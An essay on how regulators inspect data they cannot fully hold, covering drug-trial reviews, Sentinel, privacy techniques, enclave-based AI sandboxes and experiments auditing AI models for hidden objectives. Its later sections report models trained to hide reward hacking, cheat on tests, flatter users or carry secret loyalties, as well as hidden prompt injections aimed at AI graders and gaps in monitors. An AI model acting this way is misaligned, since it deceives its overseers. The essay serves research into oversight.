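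A reviewer who makes more comparisons will raise more false alarms. If she compares two groups of patients on 100 unrelated side effects, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, she should expect about five apparent differences even if the drug causes none of the side effects. Koenig and colleagues report that EMA's drug safety group reviewed 7,557 potential problems from all sources between 2009 and 2012 and found 185, about one in 40, to be genuine. Slattery does not think this justifies keeping trial data closed. Trials usually have a comparison group, which makes false alarms easier to recognise, and they supply only a small share of the reports that regulators already handle. In 2012 EMA's database received 34,174 reports from trials and 536,228 about drugs already on sale. An agency that reads raw data still needs a way to test its reviewers' apparent findings.

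### Europe's pilot with patient-level data

In 2022 EMA began testing whether its reviewers would benefit from the patient-level data that the FDA routinely receives. Companies could volunteer to submit these data in structured form with an application, and EMA or a national agency would analyse them. EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* (2024) covers the first five applications, from September 2022 to December 2023.

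EMA then surveyed 60 participants, and more than 60% responded, according to *Clinical study data pilot* (Klinglmueller, 2024). Of those who responded, 83% saw added value for assessment in at least one of several listed ways, such as understanding an application better or needing to send the company fewer questions, and 93% saw added value for choosing which trial sites to inspect. These percentages may rest on only about 40 answers.

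These figures measure what participants thought of the data, not how many problems reviewers found in the data that they would have missed in the summaries. To count those problems, EMA could have two teams assess the same application, one with the data and one without, and compare their findings. Participation was also voluntary, so a company with awkward data could stay out. Regulators could not take a refusal as a sign of problems in the data, because taking part meant extra work for any company.

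EMA warns that hiring contractors to analyse the data may reduce flexibility if the contract fixes the deliverables and timetable in advance. This matters for open-ended inspection because a contractor who notices something odd near the deadline has no obligation, and perhaps no budget, to pursue it. National agencies that were not leading an assessment also ran their own analyses and used them in their comments, so more than one team had the chance to notice a problem.

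Participants found the data most useful for complex applications and for drugs whose benefits and risks were finely balanced. EMA therefore suggests simple charts and tables for every application, with deeper analysis for selected ones. This is a sensible use of scarce statisticians, but it is less likely to catch a danger hidden in an application that everyone considers routine. Reviewers would have only the simple charts to spot it, and whoever designs those charts has to choose what to plot.

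The pilot had grown to ten applications by June 2025, according to Psarelli (2025) in *Submission of clinical study data at EMA*, and to thirteen by that December. EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026) calls the pilot successful and links it to the European Union's new pharmaceutical legislation, but it still refers readers to the interim report for evidence. Psarelli had listed a final report for late 2025 and a follow-up for late 2026.

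Under the European Commission's proposed reform, companies would systematically submit clinical study data when they first apply to sell a medicine. Psarelli estimated that the new law would come into force in 2028 or later. Until then, European regulators have to ask for the data or rely on companies to volunteer it.

The FDA is experimenting with receiving less trial data. In an announcement carried by Clinical Leader (2026), Paradigm Health describes software, built with the agency, that monitors a trial in real time and sends the FDA only the signals and data it needs for its decisions, under criteria the FDA has defined. The FDA could learn of a known danger months earlier than it would from a final report, and fewer patients' records would be exposed. But this is also predicate-checking, because the FDA receives only what its predefined criteria select. The software looks like a clear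 gain if the FDA still receives the full dataset, but if it replaced that dataset, the FDA would lose its main advantage over EMA.

### What one reviewer found in the RECORD trial

One unusually well-documented test of what patient records add involved the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. When EMA approved the drug in 2000, it required the company to run a large trial afterwards because some of the agency's advisers doubted the drug's long-term safety. The trial, RECORD, followed about 4,450 patients for five and a half years on average. Half took rosiglitazone, and the other half took only older diabetes drugs.

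RECORD was an open-label trial, so doctors and patients knew who was taking which drug. A doctor who trusts a drug may be slower to suspect that it has caused a heart attack, even without intending bias. To limit this problem, a panel of specialists who did not know which drug each patient took decided which events counted, a step called adjudication. But the panel could rule only on events that someone had referred to it.

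GSK reported that 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 on the other drugs had died of or been hospitalized for cardiovascular causes. EMA accepted the result in 2009. That October the FDA asked one of its medical officers, Thomas Marciniak, to review the cardiovascular events. Most patients' records ran to several hundred pages, and one patient's ran to 1,438, so he could not read them all. According to Cohen, he read the case report forms of 549 patients. He picked 100 of them at random and the rest because the adjudicators had disagreed about them.

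Marciniak found 70 serious problems, and by his count they favoured rosiglitazone by four to one. In eight cases, all involving patients on rosiglitazone, nobody had referred a possible event to the panel. Other problems included missed events and missing information. Nobody could have discovered any of this from the totals of 321 and 323. GSK denied wrongdoing and pointed out that an FDA inspection of the trial had found no systemic problems that would make the data unreliable.

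Small errors could matter because heart attacks were rare. The original count was 64 on rosiglitazone and 56 on the other drugs. Marciniak calculated that about 15 more in the rosiglitazone group would raise the relative risk to 1.4 and make the difference statistically significant. Even if all eight unreferred cases had been heart attacks, they would not have been enough, but he had read the forms of only about one patient in eight.

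The 70 problems he found don't show how common such problems were across the trial, because he had deliberately looked at disputed cases. But chance is a poor explanation for the four-to-one imbalance. He had read almost equal numbers of forms from the two groups, 278 and 271, and a fair coin tossed 70 times would land on the same side at least 56 times in fewer than one in 100,000 attempts. Either the trial had treated the two groups differently, or Marciniak had chosen or judged their cases differently.

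The second possibility was plausible. FDA reviewers later wrote that Marciniak seemed to have blacked out the drug names himself before reviewing the same forms, according to NEJM's *With One Big Exception FDA Reviewers Back More Benign View of Avandia* (2013). A reviewer who already suspects a drug and may remember who took it can easily find more fault with one group's paperwork than with the other's.

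An FDA advisory panel considered his findings in July 2010. Ellis Unger, a senior FDA official, told the panel that they raised important issues but called the evidence of bias "exploratory" at best. Health Imaging's *Avandia meeting concludes with 'mixed-bag'; restrictions suggested* reports that Nancy Geller, a panel member from the National Heart, Lung and Blood Institute, thought almost nothing less than adjudicating every event again would make RECORD useful. I.M. Matters' *FDA panel divided on rosiglitazone* (2010) records twelve votes for withdrawing the drug, ten for restricting its sale and strengthening the warnings, seven for stronger warnings alone and three for no change.

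That September, the EMA recommended suspending sales in Europe. The FDA kept the drug available under tight restrictions and told GSK to commission an independent review of RECORD using the patient records. Joshua Sharfstein, the FDA's deputy head, said the aim was to catch events that might not have reached the panel properly, according to MDedge.

### What the second review concluded

GSK hired the Duke Clinical Research Institute, a university group that runs and analyses trials. *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) describes how the institute's staff searched for every possible death, heart attack or stroke. A computer program scanned the trial's database and flagged 2,052 suspected heart attacks and 468 suspected strokes. Staff then read the forms, including the doctors' free-text notes, and found 49 more suspected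 heart attacks and 28 more suspected strokes. Two physicians independently judged each event without knowing which drug the patient had taken, and a committee settled any disagreement.

| Patients with each outcome | Original: rosiglitazone | Original: other drugs | Duke: rosiglitazone | Duke: other drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 64 | 56 | 68 | 60 |
| Stroke | 46 | 63 | 50 | 63 |
| Death from cardiovascular or unknown cause | 60 | 71 | 88 | 96 |
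| Death from any cause | 136 | 157 | 139 | 160 |

The number of patients with a heart attack rose by four in each group. Marciniak had thought that 15 extra patients in one group would change the result. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of heart attacks in the two groups over time, fell from 1.14 to 1.13. Mahaffey and colleagues found no evidence of bias in how the trial processed the events that doctors reported.

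Duke's physicians nevertheless disagreed with the original panel about the cause of 52 of the 251 deaths that both adjudicated, or 21%. Often the original panel had attributed a death to cancer, while Duke's physicians thought the records contained too little information to determine the cause. These disagreements were spread fairly evenly across the two treatment arms, so they changed the totals without much affecting the comparison. Finding real errors in many patient files therefore does not by itself show that a trial's result is wrong.

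The second review also had limits that more care could not have overcome. Some of the original research teams had disbanded, and some countries' rules barred access to patients' records. Duke added only 328 person-years of follow-up to the existing total of about 25,500. Its physicians judged the information insufficient for a confident decision in 35% of the events. Mahaffey and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how many events the doctors at the trial sites never reported.

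Nissen rejected Duke's review as a test of safety. He told NEJM (2013) that Duke could adjudicate only what GSK had given it, and that GSK, facing lawsuits, had a strong incentive to supply the material in a biased way. Marciniak objected to Duke's reliance on industry funding. GSK had paid for the review, and members of RECORD's own steering committee co-wrote the published account. But Duke's staff could approach trial sites directly, and the FDA had commented on the plan before they began. MDedge's *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data* reports that Preston Dunnmon, an FDA medical reviewer, found no convincing evidence that anyone had manipulated the safety results.

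Even the FDA staff who praised Duke's work thought RECORD could never settle the question, because its open-label design had affected what doctors originally recorded. The heart-attack figures were compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the rate to a 59% increase. The FDA lifted its main restrictions in November 2013, citing RECORD and the review in *Rosiglitazone-containing Diabetes Medicines* (2013). It ended the remaining safety programme in December 2015, when FDA (2015) reported no new pertinent safety information. By then few doctors were prescribing the drug; American prescriptions had already fallen from 5.1 million in 2008 to about 12,600 in 2012.

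EMA accepted GSK's totals without reading the forms. The totals turned out to be nearly right, but EMA could not have known that in 2009. Because the FDA could open the forms, one of its staff, Marciniak, could raise a specific doubt, and the agency could then order a better-designed check. His reading was a good way to find a possible problem but a poor way to test whether it was real. That test required physicians who did not know which treatment each patient had received and who followed a procedure fixed in advance.

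In *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, Wallach and colleagues (2020) compared patient-level data from other trials with summaries of the same trials and found more heart attacks and fewer cardiovascular deaths in the patient-level data. In the trials with patient-level data, rosiglitazone was consistently associated with greater cardiovascular risk, especially of heart failure. The increase in heart attacks was less certain, and it shrank when the researchers added trials for which they had only summaries.

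### When the patients do not exist

Duke's physicians had to assume that the forms described real patients. An inspector at a trial site can check this by comparing the forms with hospital charts, examining the signatures on consent forms and counting the unused pills. Agencies can visit only a few of the hundreds of sites in a large trial, and patient-level data help them choose which ones by revealing suspicious patterns, such as a site where nobody drops out or where every patient's blood pressure is nearly the same.

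Visiting trial sites can reveal fraud, as it did in a trial of the antibiotic Ketek. The FDA had asked the manufacturer, Aventis, for more evidence of safety, and the company recruited about 24,000 patients through more than 1,800 doctors. One doctor in Alabama had enrolled over 400, more than anyone else, so FDA inspectors went to her practice in 2002. David Ross, who had reviewed the drug at the FDA, recounts in *The FDA and the Case of Ketek* (2007) that they found fraud, including patients she had invented. She later went to prison. The FDA inspected nine other sites with high enrolment and found serious violations at those too. It referred four of the ten sites for criminal investigation.

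Her patients made up less than 2% of the trial, so removing them would hardly have changed the overall results. As with Madoff's forged records, a proof computed from the company's database would not have exposed the fraud. Re-analysing the data might have shown that her site was unusual, but someone would still have had to visit it to find out why.

The FDA's inspectors had seen the evidence for themselves, but in January 2003 its managers presented the trial to an outside advisory committee without mentioning the doubts about its integrity. The committee, which had received only the agency's summary of the evidence, voted 11 to 1 to recommend approval. The FDA approved Ketek in 2004, saying it had relied on other evidence, including reports from countries where the drug was already on sale.

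## Asking questions of data that the regulator never holds

Some side effects are too rare, or take too long to develop, to appear in a trial of a few thousand patients. To find them after a drug goes on sale, the FDA needs the medical records of millions of people, and insurers hold most of those. In 2007 Congress told the agency to set up a system for monitoring such data. The system, called Sentinel, lets the FDA query the records without collecting them. The FDA's team writes a program, and the insurers run it on their own computers and send back only the results.

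A remote query gives a regulator less information than an inspection but more than a zero-knowledge proof. A proof confirms a statement the regulator had already written down, whereas a query can return a number nobody expected, which may help the regulator decide what to ask next.

### How a Sentinel query works

Insurers convert their records into a common format, so that a prescription or a hospital stay is recorded the same way in every database. Suppose the FDA wants to know whether people who take a new arthritis drug get more serious infections than those who take an older one. Its scientists define the two groups, the diagnosis codes that count as a serious infection, and the period to study. Sentinel's operations centre then sends the insurers a package of code built from standard tools. Each insurer runs it and returns summary results, which the centre combines into a report. According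 to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025), each insurer keeps control of its own patient-level data.

In October 2025 the Sentinel Initiative (2025) counted 541.5 million patient identifiers in the network, although a person who changes insurer may have more than one. The network was still collecting new data on about 138.7 million people. The EMA has run a similar network, DARWIN EU, since 2022. Its coordinating centre in Rotterdam sends code to organisations across Europe that hold health records, and they return aggregate results.

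The FDA can follow up an answer with another question. In 2019 a pregnancy registry suggested that modafinil and armodafinil, two drugs for sleep disorders, might cause heart defects in babies. Two Sentinel analyses found no such link. While reviewing those results alongside other data, the FDA decided to look for other birth defects too, and a further analysis in 2022 found no link with those either.

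The first lead in that case came from outside Sentinel. The same happened with beta-blockers, when a published report described a baby whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment. The FDA used Sentinel to find out how many children take these drugs and how often the problem occurs. It then changed the warnings for the whole class of drugs, based on the Sentinel results, poison-centre data and other reports.

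Contractors currently run Sentinel's analyses. In negotiations over the industry fees that help pay for the system, the FDA proposed that its own staff run them instead. That could make follow-up easier, because the person who notices something odd in a result could write the next query.

### When the records cannot answer

Before the FDA can require a company to study a serious risk after approval, it must decide that Sentinel and the usual reports of side effects would not be enough. The agency therefore keeps an unusually good record of the questions its remote system cannot answer. From 2016 to 2021, it found Sentinel insufficient for 197 of 330 safety concerns (60%) and used it to evaluate the other 133, according to a presentation by Sentinel System (2024). Maro, Nguyen and colleagues report in *Six Years of FDA's Postmarket Active Risk Identification and Analysis System (ARIA)* that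 54 of those evaluations had ended in a regulatory decision and the rest were still in progress.

The FDA found the system insufficient for another 134 concerns between 2022 and 2024, sometimes for more than one reason. The figures exclude concerns that were mainly about pregnancy.

| Why Sentinel could not answer | Safety concerns affected |
|---|---|
| Too little structured clinical data, such as laboratory results | 60 |
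| No adequate codes for the condition or another clinical detail | 43 |
| No validated way of identifying it from the codes | 25 |
| The answer was in doctors' notes or other free text | 25 |
| The records did not follow patients for long enough | 25 |
| The study needed a link to another source of data | 21 |
| Sentinel's software could not do the analysis | 1 |

The software was the obstacle in only one case. Far more often, the insurers did not have the information. To pay for a blood test, an insurer needs to know that the patient had it, but not what the result was. Of the 405 million patients in the network with both medical and drug coverage, only 83.3 million have any laboratory results on record.

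Even an accurate code may not satisfy the FDA. Eight of the concerns involved progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare and often fatal brain infection. Researchers had a tested method for finding it in insurance claims, and about 90% of the cases it identified were genuine. The FDA still wanted either a review of patients' charts or a method developed specifically for people with multiple sclerosis, the group taking the drugs.

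The FDA has responded by linking some insurance claims to electronic health records, including some of the doctors' notes. It chose the organisations that supply these records partly because they could share raw data under agreements. So although the system was designed to leave data where they are, the need for more clinical detail has pushed it towards moving some of them.

### Searching for a problem nobody named

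Sentinel is also the best evidence that a regulator with restricted access can find more than it thought to look for. Its TreeScan software searches thousands of diagnoses at once for any that are unusually common among people who took a drug.

The search begins with a tree of diagnoses in which related conditions are grouped together. In *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data*, for example, paralytic ileus, a form of bowel obstruction, is a single leaf on one of the largest branches, diseases of the digestive system. The software tests every leaf and every branch, so it can detect one rare condition, or a small rise in each of several related conditions that would be unremarkable separately.

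*Comparison of Data Mining Methods* gives a formula for scoring each group of diagnoses, G:

LR(G) = c log(c / x) + (C − c) log((C − c) / (X − x))

Here c is the number of diagnoses in the group among people who took the drug, and x is the number among everyone. C and X are the same counts for the whole tree. The software considers only groups in which people who took the drug account for a larger share of the diagnoses than they do elsewhere in the tree.

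Suppose people on the drug account for 10,000 of 100,000 diagnoses, or 10%. They have 8 of the 20 cases of liver failure, where chance would predict 2, and 530 of the 5,000 digestive diagnoses, where chance would predict 500. On a scale where no excess scores 0, liver failure scores 5.1 and digestive disease only 0.9. The digestive group has more extra cases, but chance could easily explain them.

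The software must then correct for having searched thousands of categories. It generates many random datasets in which the drug has no effect and records the highest score in the tree for each. A real score raises an alert only if it beats at least 95% of those. This reduces false alarms but makes the search less sensitive. A reviewer who had asked only about liver failure would find 8 cases out of 20 alarming, because chance would produce that many only about once in 2,400 attempts. In a tree with 5,000 independent categories of this size, chance would produce about two such clusters. The scan would need about 10 cases out of 20 to raise an alert, so a regulator who already suspects the right problem can detect it with less evidence.

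*Assessment of Quadrivalent Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Safety* (2018) reports a large test of a version that also searches over time. It uses each patient as their own comparison, checking whether a diagnosis clusters on certain days after vaccination. The researchers did not specify in advance which illnesses to look for or which days carried the most risk. They scanned hospital and emergency-room diagnoses during the 56 days after a first dose for 1.9 million people aged 9 to 26. The scan flagged cellulitis, a skin infection, on the second and third days, and "other complications of surgical and medical procedures" on the first three days. Cellulitis was already a known side effect. The researchers examined the claims records of patients in the other category and found no sign of a new danger.

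The FDA tried the method on three drugs in 2022 and then made it part of its routine monitoring. For semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss, the scan produced alerts for nausea and diarrhoea, which doctors already knew about. It also produced alerts for obesity and sleep apnoea, which were probably common among these patients before they took the drug. For erenumab, a migraine drug, one alert was for disease of the blood vessels in the brain. To interpret that alert, the FDA still had to retrieve individual patients' histories of treatment and prescriptions, and it concluded that the drug was probably not the cause.

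The Sentinel Operations Center reports that only two scans have produced alerts that the FDA investigated as possible new safety problems, and that the FDA closed both investigations at the first stage. Scans can search without a list of suspected side effects, but they have yet to reveal a new danger in routine use. That may be because the drugs the FDA chose had no common side effects that their trials had missed.

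A scan can find an illness only if doctors have recorded a code for it or for a closely related condition. Vaping began causing severe lung injuries in 2019, but American doctors had no specific code for them until April 2020. A scan might still have found a rise in the broader group of lung diseases, but linking it to vaping would have been difficult because insurance claims rarely show who vapes.

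The scan also needs a suitable comparison, as the semaglutide alerts show. The *CBER/PRISM Methods Protocol*, written for Mini-Sentinel, the pilot programme that preceded Sentinel, explains that the software cannot adjust for every other possible cause, because these differ between illnesses. It therefore warns against inferring causation from a scan alone. Finally, the records must follow patients for long enough. A 56-day search cannot find a cancer that takes ten years to develop, and the three pilots in 2022 left out cancer and pregnancy.

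### Why some systems ration their answers

If a regulator can ask as many questions as it likes and receive exact answers, it can eventually work out the data. Suppose a hospital reports that 412 of its patients have HIV, and that 411 do when women born on 3 May 1961 are excluded. If only one patient is a woman born on that date, the two answers reveal that she has HIV. A rule against reporting small numbers would not prevent this, because both numbers are large.

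Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* that this problem is general. They considered a database that holds one secret yes-or-no fact about each of n people and reports how many people in a chosen group have a "yes". If the error in every answer is much smaller than the square root of n, someone can reconstruct almost the entire database by asking a feasible number of random questions. For a million patients, the square root is 1,000, so changing each answer by a few cases gives no real protection.

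Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, is a way to limit what anybody can learn about one person. The system adds random noise to its answers so that, for any possible output:

P(output with the person's record) ≤ e^ε × P(output without it)

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1, including someone's record can make any output at most about 2.7 times as likely.

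The system treats ε as a budget, and each answer uses up part of it. To answer a question about how many people meet a condition, a standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε, which is also the average size of the error. Under basic composition, the simplest accounting rule, the ε values of separate answers add up. If a total budget of 1 is split equally among the questions, the effect on a cluster of eight cases is as follows.

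| Number of questions | Budget for each | Scale of the noise | Chance that the noise exceeds eight cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 45% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 92% |

A regulator will almost certainly see the cluster if it asks only one question, but if it asks a hundred, it might receive an answer of 140 or −63 and learn almost nothing from it.

If the designers accept a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails, a more careful calculation reduces the noise for 100 questions from 100 to about 54, which is still far too much for a cluster of eight. The reduction grows with the number of questions, because the noise under this calculation rises roughly with the square root of that number.

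A system can also search many categories and release only the name of the one with the largest excess. It can use noise with a scale of 2 however many categories it searches. Among 5,000 categories, the largest noise value would typically be about 16. A cluster of eight would usually be missed, but an excess of 40 would almost certainly be selected if no other category had a real excess. A broad search with strong privacy can therefore find large problems but will often miss small ones.

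Rationing makes it harder to follow up. A regulator who uses up the budget on routine questions in January has nothing left when a whistle-blower calls in June, and one who saves it may miss something in the meantime. An agency whose staff face penalties for leaking could reasonably receive more exact answers than the public. Differential privacy of this kind also protects individuals rather than firms. It would hide whether a particular borrower had defaulted but would do little to conceal a bank's overall default rate.

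### Adding up risks across firms

Some financial risks don't show up in any one firm's records. Suppose three banks have each insured against losses with the same insurer. Each bank's contract may look safe to an examiner who sees only that bank's records, but the insurer might be unable to pay all three at once.

Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2012), in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*, proposed that financial institutions calculate their total exposures together without revealing their own figures. The method, secure multi-party computation, splits each secret number into random pieces. In a simple version, three banks have exposures of 40, 25 and 35 billion dollars, and they use arithmetic that returns to zero at 1,000.

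| | Piece for bank A | Piece for bank B | Piece for bank C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A's exposure | 310 | 905 | 825 | 2,040, which becomes 40 |
| Bank B's exposure | 600 | 150 | 275 | 1,025, which becomes 25 |
| Bank C's exposure | 720 | 480 | 835 | 2,035, which becomes 35 |
| Total each bank reports | 630 | 535 | 935 | 2,100, which becomes 100 |

Each of the three banks splits its number into three pieces, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. It then adds up the pieces it holds and reports only the sum. The three sums give the total of 100 billion dollars, and the pieces that any one bank receives look random. Abbe and colleagues also showed how to calculate measures of concentration, which indicate whether a few institutions hold most of a risk.

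A regulator with power over all three banks can demand the figures. The method is more useful when some of the institutions are in other countries or are hedge funds that no single agency supervises. It could then reveal a danger that a full inspection of one bank would miss. But somebody must first decide which exposures to add up, and a bank can lie about its exposures. Two of the banks could also work out the third's figure by subtracting their own from the total.

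### Running the regulator's program on a firm's computer

The insurers in Sentinel do not make the drugs the FDA is studying, so they have little reason to falsify results. A bank or an AI developer that ran a regulator's program on its own records might alter the program or invent the answer. A secure enclave is designed to prevent this. It is hardware that runs a program on data without letting the hardware's operator read the data, and it can attest to which program ran.

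When the program starts, the processor computes a hash of it and signs the hash, together with a fresh random number from the regulator, using a key that the manufacturer has certified. The regulator checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the approved program, and confirms that the random number is its own, to rule out a replayed message. Enclaves are much faster than zero-knowledge proofs. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) cites studies in which running an AI model in an enclave took less than 7% longer, while FlashProve's overhead is 70 to 95 times. But the regulator has to trust the chip and its manufacturer.

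The European Union's AI Act requires each member state to establish at least one "regulatory sandbox", where companies can test AI systems under supervision before selling them. KNOX is a design for such a sandbox that keeps the model's weights hidden from regulators. It uses enclaves to test AI agents, which are models that take actions such as sending emails or running commands.

When a user gives the agent a task, a planner model writes an ordered list of the actions the task should require. The system adds the operating-system functions those actions need, the privacy laws that apply, and conditions for stopping, and fixes all of this in a manifest before a second model, the executor, begins work. A monitor compares each action with the manifest and blocks it if the tool, the inputs or the order differs. The monitor records every action, allowed or blocked, in a chain of hashes, and regulators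 receive this record with a signature from the hardware.

Duddu and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using simulated versions of tools such as Gmail and Slack. The monitor blocked every attempt to use a tool outside the plan. It could not detect operating-system calls made from inside a tool, so on its own it stopped only 74% of unauthorised calls. Restrictions in the operating system stopped the rest. Checking compliance with privacy law was harder because it required another AI model to judge each disclosure. That judge blocked all the unlawful disclosures by two of the tested models but only 81.8% of those by the third. It also blocked between 4% and 10% of the lawful ones.

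Although KNOX's manifest is a predicate, it can catch some unanticipated misconduct, because it lists what the agent may do and the monitor blocks everything else. That includes tricks nobody has thought of, but also harmless improvisation. The monitor cannot detect harm in an action that the manifest allows. If the planner wrote a plan to send customers a misleading offer that broke no privacy law, KNOX would make the executor follow the plan exactly.

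Duddu and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the share of blocked actions to decide whether an agent is ready for release. They would learn more from reading the record. They might see, for instance, that an agent had tried to contact the same outside server in forty unrelated tasks, which a percentage would not show.

KNOX's security depends on assumptions that may not hold for a regulator facing a determined company. Duddu and colleagues assume that both models come from trusted public sources and that an attacker can tamper only with outside material the agent reads. They exclude attacks by anyone with physical access to the machine, which an AI developer has if it runs the enclave in its own data centre. Researchers have used such access to extract secrets from enclaves by placing a device between the processor and its memory. Attackers who control the host computer may also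 learn secrets from the timing of its operations. The hardware's signature does not directly show that the operating-system restrictions for each task were in place, a gap that Duddu and colleagues leave to future work.

### An AI reader that releases only a short report

A conventional program calculates only what its programmers thought to include. An AI model inside an enclave could read all of a firm's emails, loan files or training records and report anything that looked wrong. Bicakci proposes a similar system for public agencies that award research grants. The model reads each application inside an enclave and releases scores, written reasons, a note of its uncertainties and suggestions about what human reviewers should examine. A signed record identifies the model, scoring rules and application used to produce each report. A human panel makes the final decision.

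Using such a reader on a firm's files would bring a regulator closer to having the "competent subordinates" in *Morgan* than a proof could, because the reader could flag a problem that nobody had asked about. But the regulator would have to rely on the reader's judgment, and Bicakci stresses that attestation can show that the approved model ran but not that it judged well.

The regulator could test the reader by planting faults in a set of sample files. If the reader found 45 out of 50, its true success rate on faults of that kind would probably be between 78% and 97%. But the regulator can only plant faults that somebody has imagined, so the test provides little evidence about other faults. The results may also not carry over to another firm, just as KNOX's judge did worse with one executor than with the other two. A second reader would help if it made different mistakes. Two independent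 readers that each missed 10% of faults would both miss only 1%, but models trained on similar data are likely to overlook many of the same things. Outside evaluators who use AI to analyse a company's records face the same difficulty.

The firm may also try to influence the reader. Bicakci warns that grant applicants could use white text, metadata or invisible characters to hide instructions telling the model to award a high score. His design removes such material and records what it found, but he regards the problem as open-ended. A regulated firm would have many more places to hide instructions because it writes most of its own files. It could also test its records on a copy of the reader, as it could with any search program, unless it had already committed to them.

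The length of the report creates another conflict. A firm will want it short, because even a brief text can reveal a valuable secret. A 256-bit encryption key fits into 64 characters. If the firm can edit the report before release, it can remove the finding that matters most. If the report consists only of tick boxes, the reader cannot describe a problem that has no box. As a compromise, the reader could name, say, twenty files that deserve attention, and an official with clearance could open them on the firm's premises.

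That official should also read a random sample of the files the reader did not flag. Even if she opened 299 and found nothing wrong, almost 10,000 of a million files could still be faulty. Somebody has to be allowed to read some of a firm's real records to learn what the reader misses in them.

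## How much access finds hidden faults in AI models

Researchers can measure what auditors miss by planting a fault in an AI model and asking them to find it without telling them what it is. If the researchers vary what the auditors may see, they can also measure how much each kind of access helps.

Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access. It adds some numerical detail to the replies, such as the probability the model assigned to each word. White-box access reveals the model's internal activity, or activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes a text. A developer may also let auditors train the model further or search its training data.

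Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) called black-box access the necessary minimum and asked when auditors need more. Several experiments have since tested whether black-box access is enough.

### The 2025 auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an "auditing game". The researchers gave a language model a hidden objective, trained the model not to reveal it, and had teams look for it without being told what it was. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores from the system that grades a model instead of doing what its users want. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this objective produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting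 chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An auditor wins by identifying the single objective behind all these habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams in an auditing game found the model's hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues note that a team with the model's weights and training data found it, while the team limited to the public interface did not. This fits the view that black-box access is insufficient, but one team's failure is weak evidence. The game also does not show whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

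### Weights or training data?

AI agents can play the same game many times, starting afresh each time, whereas people know the answer after their first attempt. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which turn activations into something an auditor can read. The agent won 13% of the time, and it often lost because it fixed on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

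In 2026 Anthropic ran the game without the training data, and an AI auditor with the older interpretability tools won less than 3% of the time. Those tools had worked by helping the auditor trace the odd habits to the data that caused them. A regulator who gets a model's weights but not its training data may therefore gain little.

A newer tool raised the rate to between 12% and 15%. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct it from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic tested whether its models would take destructive actions while coding, these descriptions suggested in 16% of cases that the model suspected it was being tested. The model's replies never mentioned this, so an auditor who saw only the replies would have had no reason to doubt the results.

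But the descriptions can be wrong. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which a second model had to pick the true description of an activation. It always succeeded when the alternatives described other activations. When the alternative was a fluent description containing one, two or four false claims, it chose correctly only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic reads the descriptions for broad themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. A regulator could likewise treat the descriptions as leads but should not base a refusal on them alone.

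### Better evidence does not always lead to the right answer

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. Some models flatter every user, some invent citations, and others disparage laws to regulate AI. An AI investigator questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. It had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

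| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus summaries of an automated auditor's tests | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that writes many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |

The best tools were black-box. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly reduced it on the hardest. Altering the activations to increase honesty produced confessions to faults the models did not have, and the investigator wasted time pursuing them.

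The investigator also failed to understand good evidence. Some models cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the answers the tests expected. A white-box tool detected internal activity related to the format of programming competitions, which was a strong clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank similarly had the facts but did not understand their significance.

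Some models gave only praise to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everybody else, which ordinary conversation rarely exposed. When one of the black-box tools made these models write the user's side of a conversation, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator noticed, compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the favouritism in 29 of 32 attempts on two of the models. Open-ended inspection should work this way, by following up unexpected details, and here it required no access to the weights.

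### How much the auditor must already know

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, varied what auditors knew instead of what they could see. They trained small open models to favour one politician in narrow circumstances, then tested them with a fixed set of black-box techniques. The techniques detected nothing when the auditor knew only that a model might have a hidden objective, when the auditor knew to look for a secret loyalty, or when the auditor also knew the circumstances that triggered it. Once the auditor also knew which politician to ask about, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time.

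A regulator would therefore have needed to know most of the predicate before learning anything from black-box questions. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data did better. It could pick out the offending examples, although it became less precise as those examples became rarer.

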